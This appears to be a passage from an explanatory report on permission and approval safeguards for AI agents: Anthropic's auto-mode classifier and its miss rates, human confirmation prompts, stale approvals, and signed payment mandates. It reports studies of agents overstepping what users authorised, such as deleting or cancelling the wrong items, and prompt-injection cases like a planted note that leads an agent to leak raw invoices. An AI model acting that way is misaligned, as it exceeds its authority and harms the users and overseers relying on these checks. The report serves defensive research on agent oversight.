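3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of sub-agents.

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes Claude's explanations, so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results of tool calls, where an attacker could plant instructions. But this means the classifier can't check facts the agent has looked up. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether it is the right one.

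It then works in two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it would block, the second stage reviews the same material, reasoning step by step before deciding. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

The second look also lets through a larger share of dangerous actions. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had overeagerly gone beyond what the user had authorised. The quick stage missed 6.6% of them and the full process missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

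In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history, but the phrase looks enough like permission that the classifier allows it.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code doesn't normally ask the user about it. The agent receives the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running unattended, it stops instead.

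Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since March. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases. After changes, the classifier missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, are now in a category the classifier should never approve.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest models with no permission checks. The models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier.

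New sessions on most individual and team plans began starting in auto mode on 14 August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Why one test found 17% missed and another 81%

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode in April. They wrote 128 requests for four routine tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting services and deleting old stored files. Each request left something vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a colleague's job had nearly the same name. The researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to act on.

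The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items outside the user's request. Auto mode allowed 115 of those, a miss rate of 81%.

File edits explain part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. In the test, files inside the project recorded the state of the jobs and stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the proper command, it often edited these files directly, and auto mode allows such edits without a classifier check. Of the 142 unsafe actions, 51 were edits of this kind. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 actions it did check, or 70%.

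The remaining gap comes mostly from the difficulty of the cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. To tell them apart, the classifier would need to know who owned each job, but Anthropic hides the tool results that contain this information. The classifier also wrongly blocked 32% of the safe actions it saw on these tasks. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they couldn't include mistakes that nobody noticed.

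| Test of auto mode | Cases | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic, March: synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April: vague requests, all actions | 142 | 81% |
| Ji and colleagues, April: only actions the classifier saw | 91 | 70% |
| Anthropic, August: commands swapped into testers' prompts | 1,053 | 11% |

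Auto mode's miss rate depends on which dangerous actions are tested, so none of these figures is its general miss rate. The 81% figure also comes from one model and one deliberately hard set of tasks. Deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without that job the rate is 64%. People might have done badly on the same tasks, but Ji and colleagues didn't test people.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several automatic approval systems in October. In 682 programming tasks with a hidden hazard, the agent caused harm in 19.7% when every command ran without approval and in 14.8% with Anthropic's auto mode. The study used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier and a Chinese model as the agent, so the result tests auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells.

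They trace the failures to the problem Willison raised, that a command's text may not show what it will do. One example is "make clean", which runs whatever steps a project's Makefile lists under "clean". It deletes temporary files in one folder and the source code in another. A person who sees that command in an approval prompt has no more information than the classifier.

The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records which files it changes and which connections it attempts. A model reviews this record and decides whether to allow the command. If it refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper reduced the share of the 682 tasks that ended in harm to 6.7%. In a second set of tasks, where the danger was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 7.8% with Caper. Caper wrongly blocked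 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

The same report of effects could go to a person. But rehearsing a command works only when the harness can contain and undo the changes, so it would help more with files on the traveller's own computer than with her ticket.

### What experienced users do

When people can choose, many stop approving each step and watch the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code while manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions.

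Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt than someone who lets the agent run and steps in when it goes wrong.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of interest in it. This is plausible, but the figures compare beginners with people who kept using the product for hundreds of sessions. Those people may have been more confident from the start, and they may also set harder tasks that need more correction.

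The reasons for interrupting matter more. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reasons were:

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue by themselves | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing | 7% |
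| To change the requirements | 5% |

The list isn't complete, but it doesn't include stopping a dangerous action. People who watch an agent mostly seem to improve its work, so the higher interruption rate is weak evidence that they would catch something like a deletion in time, which at PocketOS would have meant within nine seconds.

Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting.

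In a different sample, of nearly a million tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's public API, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A harness that asked for approval only on those would ask once in about 125 calls. A user would reach the fiftieth prompt, where Anthropic's testers were catching 5% of dangerous actions, after more than 6,000 calls.

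That estimate is optimistic for two reasons. About half the calls came from software engineering, where most work is easy to undo, while an agent that books travel or answers customers would reach irreversible steps more often. Claude also judged each call separately and could not always tell whether the action was real or part of a test.

### Too many prompts, or a weak safeguard?

These results could mean that confirmation is a weak safeguard because people tend to approve whatever the agent proposes. They could also mean that people can judge a request well enough but stop reading when a program asks dozens of times a day about commands they can't interpret.

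The fall from 17% to 5% supports the second reading, and so do users' accounts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that how users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, approval was automatic, in some cases because the user had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows anything in the script to run.

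*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A harness that stops asking after 20 approvals could therefore be dropping the confirmation step because the person was tired.

But fatigue can't be the only cause. Early in the session, before fatigue had much time to build up, about five out of six of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. Two other experiments tested whether better or fewer prompts would help.

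Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, changed what the prompt contained. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the final request looks wrong.

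They recruited 80 volunteers, divided them among four versions of the prompt and gave each person 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
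| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the invoices, the last version showed the user's own words about totals next to a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't label the request as a violation.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per version, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the malicious requests. When the danger ran through several intermediate files, neither of the last two versions helped more than the other.

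Reading a good prompt also takes time. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take nearly half an hour, and few people would keep that up. So a designer who wants people to read detailed prompts has to send fewer of them.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which fewer prompts were not enough. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

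| How permission worked | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model let some actions through and referred the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model referred ten actions to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. People still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions. But cutting the prompts from 18 to ten may be too small a change to matter, and people don't tire much in an 11-minute session.

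The group that set rules did worst because participants mostly put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the prompts came up. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so its members may have differed from those in the other groups.

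Some approvals in Yan's experiment were not lapses of attention. Thirty of the 34 people asked to approve every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have welcomed the suggestion. Only 12 let it read bank transactions.

People did much better in these two experiments than in Anthropic's. Where a prompt described each request, they caught between 45% and 76% of the bad ones, except in Yan's group with rules. The most likely reason is that bad requests were more common. They made up half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment and seven of 18 in Yan's, while Anthropic's testers saw one among many harmless commands. Someone who has just refused two requests reads the third carefully. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, as they are in ordinary use.

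None of the three experiments tested the traveller's situation, in which she sees very few prompts and rarely a bad one. She has some advantages over Anthropic's testers, because the money is hers and she can understand a price and a date more easily than a shell command. But she also expects to pay, so yes is the natural answer even when the date is wrong. A prompt that reads "You asked for Friday. This flight leaves on Saturday, costs 280 euros and can't be refunded" would let her compare the flight with her request, while a button marked "Approve payment" would make her rely on memory. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether an action can be undone.

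## What can change between approval and action?

A person can read a prompt carefully, be right to approve it and still get something she didn't agree to, because the action runs after she approves what is on her screen. While a traveller decides whether to approve a booking, the fare may rise, the agent may change the order, or she may press Stop on another device. This check-to-use gap arises partly because the agent needs time to choose an action after looking at a page, and partly because the person may take seconds or days to answer.

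### The seconds between a screenshot and a click

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay between an agent's screenshot and the click or keystroke based on it. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out ten tasks on a virtual Linux desktop, such as managing files, running commands and using a browser. The mean delay was 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. If a window pops up over a button during that delay, the agent still clicks where the button was, whereas a person who saw the window would hold back.

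Xu's defence checks the screen again just before acting. The software compares the area around the planned click, the rest of the screen and the list of open windows with the earlier view. If any of them has changed too much, it holds the click. This stopped the action in all 180 trials where the screen visibly changed, raised no false alarms in 30 undisturbed trials and added less than 0.1 seconds per action. Asking a model to check again would have taken about five seconds, nearly as long as the gap itself.

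The check stopped only one of the 45 trials in which the page's underlying code changed but the screen looked the same, and an unrelated animation triggered that stop. Zero false alarms in 30 is also weak evidence, since the true rate could be as high as about 10%. Xu tuned the thresholds on a quiet desktop, where a change in 0.2% of the screen was unusual. A page with a video or rotating advertisements would change far more than that.

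Software inside the browser can detect changes that a screenshot can't. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites where something changed while the agent was deciding. In one test, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 when the agent looked and $700 when it clicked, and all ten agents failed. Three of them could handle layout changes because they identified a button by its place in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. That didn't help when the price changed, because the button was still the right one.

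Warning the agent in its instructions that pages can change made no measurable difference. Jiang and colleagues then added a monitor to one of the agents that recorded changes to the page while the model was thinking and aborted the action if it found any. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the monitor and in none with it, over ten runs of each. About 0.13 seconds still passed between the last check and the click, compared with around ten seconds of planning. However, the monitor can also stop the agent because of harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement.

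### Checks that go stale between tool calls

The same gap exists when an agent works without a screen. Suppose it reads the traveller's calendar, sees that Friday is free and books a flight for that day with a second tool call. If a colleague adds a Friday meeting after the first call but before the second, the agent books the flight using outdated information.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this pattern in 66 tasks covering banking, travel, office work and team chat. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks contained a check that a later step relied on. This counts opportunities for the fault, since nothing has to change in between. They then tried three defences with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent:

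| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the request to discourage checking first and acting later | Risky plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Automatically flagging risky pairs of tool calls | Caught 25% at best, and 14% in the agent's own plans |
| Fusing the check and the action into one tool | Average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |
| All three together | Runs with the flaw fell from 12% to 8% |

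On 66 tasks, a fall from 12% to 8% is a difference of only about three runs, so it could be chance. Fusing the tools had by far the largest effect because the model no longer runs between the check and the action. But fusing can't remove a person's thinking time, which a confirmation depends on.

There is little research on this problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, found two papers on it, *Mind the Gap* and a study of ten browser agents, neither of which involved a person approving anything. The person's part of the gap is probably longer than the software's, since volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took a median of 16 to 39 seconds to answer each prompt, depending on its design.

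How quickly an approval becomes outdated depends on what it covers. *Approved Too Late* (2026) replayed decisions about proposed changes in five simulated systems that adjust themselves as conditions shift. After the same delay, between 5.3% and 48.4% of the decisions would have been different, depending on the system. An expiry time alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an approval is still valid. The paper argues that every approval also needs a rule for checking its validity when the action runs, and a planned fallback for when it has expired.

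### What a sound approval contains

A harness that stores only "yes" cannot later check whether the approval still applies. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system whose approvals hold enough detail for this check. In the paper's example, a company approves payment of an invoice and then blocks the supplier before the payment runs. The request and the caller are unchanged, but the approval refers to a state of the task that no longer exists, so the system refuses the payment.

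For the flight, the approval record would need:

| Part of the approval | For the traveller's flight | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action and its arguments | Pay this airline 280 euros for the 10:40 on Friday, with this card | The agent or the page substitutes another payment |
| The state it assumed | Fare 280 euros, 220 refundable until midnight tomorrow, execution version 8 | A yes to old facts or an abandoned plan takes effect |
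| A single use | This payment step, once | A retry or a second worker pays again |
| An expiry time | 15:10 today | A forgotten yes takes effect next week |
| The approver's identity | The traveller, logged in on her phone | Someone else, or the agent, answers for her |

A confirmation prompt has to take its details from the action itself. In a browser, a dishonest page controls its button labels and can influence the model, so a prompt that copies a label or uses the model's summary can misstate the action. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form the browser is about to submit. It shows them in the browser's own window frame, where the page can't alter them, with "Deny" as the default. As the request leaves, the software compares the recipient and amount with the approved ones. If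 either differs, it aborts the action and asks again.

In 24 test scenarios, this cut the attack success rate from at least 68% without the card to zero on every model tested. The agents also completed 78% of legitimate tasks. But the tests used a simulated person who read the card diligently, and real people approve many things they shouldn't. The comparison made when the request is sent is also too narrow for a flight, because a switch from Friday to Saturday at the same price would pass.

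A harness can stop the agent from changing an action by saving it while it awaits approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes storing the tool's name, its arguments and the particular records they refer to, then running the saved call after approval. If the harness asked the model to write the call again, the model might write it differently. But the saved call can still be out of date by the time it runs, for example if a fare has risen.

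In *Faramesh* (2026), the system records a person's approval as one more fact in its state, then evaluates the action again under its rules before deciding whether to release it. It can therefore still refuse an approved payment if the supplier is now on a blocked list.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane and Yerramsetti, 2026) describes a system that rechecks only the facts on which a decision was based. In a replay of 42 scripted cases, later events invalidated 15 approvals. The system held 14 of those actions before they ran and had to compensate for the other because its effect had already happened. The comparison system was designed never to recheck approvals, so the replay shows how the method works but not how often it would help.

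A harness that asks again after every change would soon wear the person out, so it should ask only when certain facts change. For the flight, those are the price, date, flight number, airports and refund terms, but not the number of free seats.

An approved action can also do more than the person agreed to. In the invoice example, the database might send a notification that nobody approved whenever an invoice changes to "paid". EffectMatch runs the change without making it permanent and compares everything that changed with the approval. If they differ, it undoes the whole change. In tests on 206 business tasks, it stopped every incorrect change and let every correct one through. Like Caper's trial runs of commands, this works only where the software can undo the change, which rules out an airline payment.

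### A fare that rises while the traveller decides

Suppose the traveller asked for a flight under 300 euros and the agent has found one for 280.

| Time | What happens | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00:00 | The agent reads a fare of 280 euros | The fare and the time |
| 15:00:06 | The harness holds the payment and asks question 17 | Question 17 is open, for 280 euros, until 15:10 |
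| 15:00:25 | The airline raises the fare to 340 euros | Nothing, since it hasn't looked again |
| 15:00:40 | She presses "Approve" | One unused approval, for 280 euros |
| 15:00:41 | The harness reads the fare again and finds 340 | The approval is void, and no payment has left |
| 15:00:42 | The harness asks question 18 | Question 18 is open, for 340 euros |

Without the step at 15:00:41, the agent would click "Pay" on a page that now shows 340 euros. The record would show that she had approved the payment, but she would be charged 60 euros more than she had agreed to.

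The new question should include what changed: "The fare rose from 280 to 340 euros while you were deciding. That is over your limit of 300. You haven't paid anything." She could then pay 340 euros or have the agent look for another flight. If the prompt reappeared with only a new price, she might think her first press hadn't registered and press again.

If the fare had dropped to 260 euros, asking again would waste her time. The agent can treat the approved price as a maximum, because a lower price is better for her as long as nothing else has changed. Dates and airports have to match exactly, because the agent can't assume a different one would suit her.

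The fare could still rise between 15:00:41 and the moment the payment arrives. The harness can close this gap by sending the condition with the payment, as in "charge 280 euros, and refuse if the price is different", so that the airline compares the price and takes the money in one step. The airline has to build support for this into its service. For ordinary web pages, Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers accept a click together with a condition and carry out the click only if the condition still holds. No browser offers agents this yet, so on a website the harness can only check as close to the click as possible, which shortens the gap but doesn't close it.

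### Approvals that wait for days

Many approvals take much longer than 40 seconds. A manager may be on holiday when an agent asks to pay an invoice, and a program that keeps the request only in memory would lose it if its computer restarted.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes how agents on the company's servers can wait for a person's answer without running. The program calls a function that saves the task and stops it. The question can stay open for months, and when someone answers, the service resumes the task where it left off.

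An agent that pauses for approval may not resume exactly where it stopped. LangChain's agent framework, LangGraph, divides an agent's work into blocks of code called nodes. LangChain warns that when the person answers, LangGraph runs the paused node again from its first line, repeating everything before the pause. If a node reserves a hotel room and then asks the traveller to approve the flight, her answer causes a second reservation.

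LangChain recommends putting side effects after the pause or in a separate node. A side effect that has to come before the pause should be safe to repeat, for example because it carries an idempotency key. Even then, answers can be mismatched in a node with several questions. LangGraph matches them to questions by order, so if the second run skips a question, the user's approval of a fare could be treated as approval of a suitcase.

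Cloudflare's Code Mode, in which the model writes a short program that calls several tools, also reruns the program from the start after an approval. It keeps a log of finished calls and reuses their saved results, so it doesn't make the same reservation twice. But if the program looked up the fare on Monday and the traveller approved on Thursday, the second run would presumably receive Monday's fare. The harness has to look up the fare again after the approval, outside the replay. LangChain similarly advises reading prices, stock and policies again after a long pause, before changing anything.

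A long wait therefore needs two deadlines, one for answering the question and another for acting on the answer. Cloudflare's example gives an approver seven days to respond. If she approves on the sixth day, the action should run soon afterwards, using facts from that day. If the harness can't run it, her approval shouldn't stay valid for another week.

The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an approval request. LangGraph waits indefinitely unless the developer adds a time limit. Cloudflare's sample code sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24 hours. At the deadline it can pass the request on or refuse the action automatically.

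Refusal is the right default for the flight, because the traveller can book later at whatever the fare is then. But if an agent asks permission to shut off a leaking valve, refusing by default lets the damage continue. Treating silence as approval, however, would remove the protection whenever someone missed a question. When delay is dangerous, the person should choose the fallback in advance, and the prompt should show it: "If you don't answer by 15:10, the agent will close the valve."

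Passing a question to someone else helps only if that person has the authority to answer it. No manager can approve the traveller's flight for her, so the reminder should go to her. If she doesn't answer by the deadline, the task should end with the message "You didn't answer in time, so the agent didn't book."

### Two answers to one question

The longer a question stays open, the more likely it is to get two answers. The traveller may have the same prompt on her phone and her laptop. In a company, two managers may open the same request at the same time, and one may approve what the other refuses.

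The harness must first match each answer to its question. Model Context Protocol requires this in its tasks extension, which lets a server pause a tool call to ask for input. Each question has a key that the server must never reuse during that task. The server should ignore an answer if its key is unknown, already answered or replaced by a newer question. In the fare example, a late "Approve" from the laptop would carry the key of question 17, so it couldn't approve the 340 euros in question 18.

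The server confirms receipt of answers with an empty reply, which doesn't show the sender whether an answer counted. If someone refuses a payment a second after a colleague has approved it, she could believe she has stopped it. The harness should read the task's state again and show her the result.

Unique keys still don't settle what happens when two valid answers to question 17 arrive at nearly the same time, or when an approval meets a Stop. The harness can settle both if every answer, every cancellation and every use of an approval has to pass through the task's recorded state in one indivisible step:

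```
on an answer to question q:
    in one step:
        if state is "awaiting confirmation" and q is open:
            close q and save the answer with the person's identity
            state = "working"
        otherwise: reply that q is closed and show the current state

on Stop, while the task is unfinished:
    in one step:
        close any open question
        version = version + 1
        state = "cancellation requested"

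when the approved action is about to leave:
    check that the facts in the approval still hold
    in one step:
        if state is "working" and the approval is unused,
           unexpired and labelled with the current version:
            mark it used
        otherwise: don't send the action
    send the action
```

Because each step is indivisible, one of two simultaneous events always comes first, and the other finds the state already changed. The harness doesn't have to compare the clocks on two phones, which may disagree. For an approval and a Stop, there are three possible orders:

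| Order of events | Result |
|---|---|
| Stop, then approval | The question has closed, and the approval has no effect |
| Approval, then Stop, then the payment's turn to leave | The approval carries an old version number, so the payment stays in the harness |
| Approval, then the harness marks it used, then Stop | The payment may be in flight, and the harness has to find out what happened |

The harness marks the approval as used before it sends the action, just as it logs a payment before making it, so that a crash in between can't lead to a second payment. EffectMatch also marks the approval first, so it is already marked as used when a competing worker or a retry checks it.

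With two managers, the company also has to choose a rule for whose answer counts. If either may decide, the first answer settles the request. But if a refusal arrives just after an approval, the harness should treat it as a request to stop instead of discarding it, because it can still prevent an action that hasn't been sent yet.

If both managers must agree, the task should stay in "awaiting confirmation" until the second approval, and one refusal should stop it. Cloudflare's sample code for several approvers keeps a list of rejections, but the function that counts approvals doesn't check it. Someone who copied the sample unchanged could run an action that one manager had refused. In another sample, the button sends the name "admin" whoever presses it, so the log would show the same approver every time. The approver's identity should come from their login, not from a value the screen sends.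 Both samples are short teaching examples, not products.

### When the yes goes to another company's agent

The traveller's harness can enforce all this for its own actions. But if her agent hands the booking to a travel company's agent over A2A, the travel company decides how to interpret her approval.

A2A has a state for tasks that need authorisation. The travel company's agent can pause in that state, and her own agent can then pause its task too, passing the request back to her. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, an August 2026 post from a project that builds identity tools for agents, examines what happens to her answer. The current draft of A2A "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the authorisation. The company that runs the agent, the issuer of the credential or an extension to the protocol has to define them.

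Under the draft, an agent mustn't treat the pause itself as permission for anything or assume that an approval covers later messages in the same task. If the traveller approves the fare and the travel company's agent then tries to add insurance, her approval doesn't automatically cover the insurance, though the company could set rules under which it does.

This is a reasonable division of work, since a protocol for every kind of agent can't list every kind of permission. But the traveller has no standard way to learn what her approval will cover, how long it will last or how to withdraw it. AGNTCY sketches a signed permission that would contain the task's identifier, the person who approved it, the agents in the chain, the permitted action and its target, and an expiry time. It doesn't issue such permissions yet.

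An A2A message also doesn't name the requested operation. The request is free text that the receiving agent interprets, so ordinary software has no field to compare with the approval. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation. The declaration should only be able to narrow the caller's permissions, since otherwise an agent could gain a permission by claiming it.

Until a standard exists, the traveller's harness should include the limits in its request, ask the travel company to come back for approval of the exact fare, and keep the payment step on her side if it can.

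### Signed payment mandates

For payments, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) defines what an approval covers. Kaushik, the technology chief of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, says Google has contributed AP2 to the Alliance. Mastercard has contributed a related method of proving what a user authorised.

AP2 turns the approval into a mandate, a digitally signed document that other companies can check for themselves. It uses one mandate for what the person is buying and another for the payment. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with the traveller present would go like this:

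1. The airline puts together the exact checkout (Friday, 10:40, 280 euros) and signs it.
2. Her agent prepares the two mandates. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code calculated from its contents that would come out differently if anything in it changed.
3. A "trusted surface" shows her the purchase and obtains her signature. This has to be ordinary software with no language model in it.
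4. The company that holds her card details checks the payment mandate and releases a credential for the payment.
5. The airline checks that the hash in the mandate matches the checkout it signed, and completes the sale.
6. Signed receipts go back to her agent, and the payment receipt also goes to the company that holds her card details.

In UCP, the shopping protocol that AP2 works with, the buyer's side signs a mandate that includes the airline's signature. If the fare rises from 280 to 340 euros, the airline has to issue a new checkout, whose hash doesn't match the old mandate. The airline may honour the 280 euros it signed or refuse the sale, but it can't present the buyer's signature as consent to 340.

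This moves the check from her harness to the companies that take the money, so it works even if her agent is faulty or hijacked. The mandates and receipts together can serve as evidence in a dispute.

When she isn't there to approve the final purchase, she signs "open" mandates in advance that set conditions, such as a direct flight to Lisbon on Friday for under 300 euros. They also name the agent's own signing key, so that no other agent can use them. Once the agent finds a flight, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase, and the companies check them against her conditions. (Older descriptions, such as an earlier copy of AP2's documentation, use the names "Intent Mandate" and "Cart Mandate".)

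An open mandate lets the agent respond to a changing fare without asking her again. A rise from 280 to 290 euros is within her limit, but a rise to 340 exceeds it. But the conditions cover only what she thought to include. If she didn't mention luggage or departure times, a 5 am flight that doesn't include a suitcase would satisfy the mandate.

An agent could also buy two flights with one open mandate by presenting it twice. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate until it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt. The shopping agent has to follow this rule, but AP2 treats that agent as a potential attacker and considers it the participant most likely to run on a language model. The companies that check mandates should therefore keep their own record of used mandates.

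A signed mandate is also harder to withdraw than an approval in the harness. If the traveller presses Stop, the harness can void its own record at once, but the airline may already have a copy of the mandate, and her signature on it is still valid. AP2 recommends giving open mandates the shortest life that lets the agent finish its task. If a flight search should take ten minutes but the mandate lasts until Friday, the mandate might still be usable for several days after she presses Stop.
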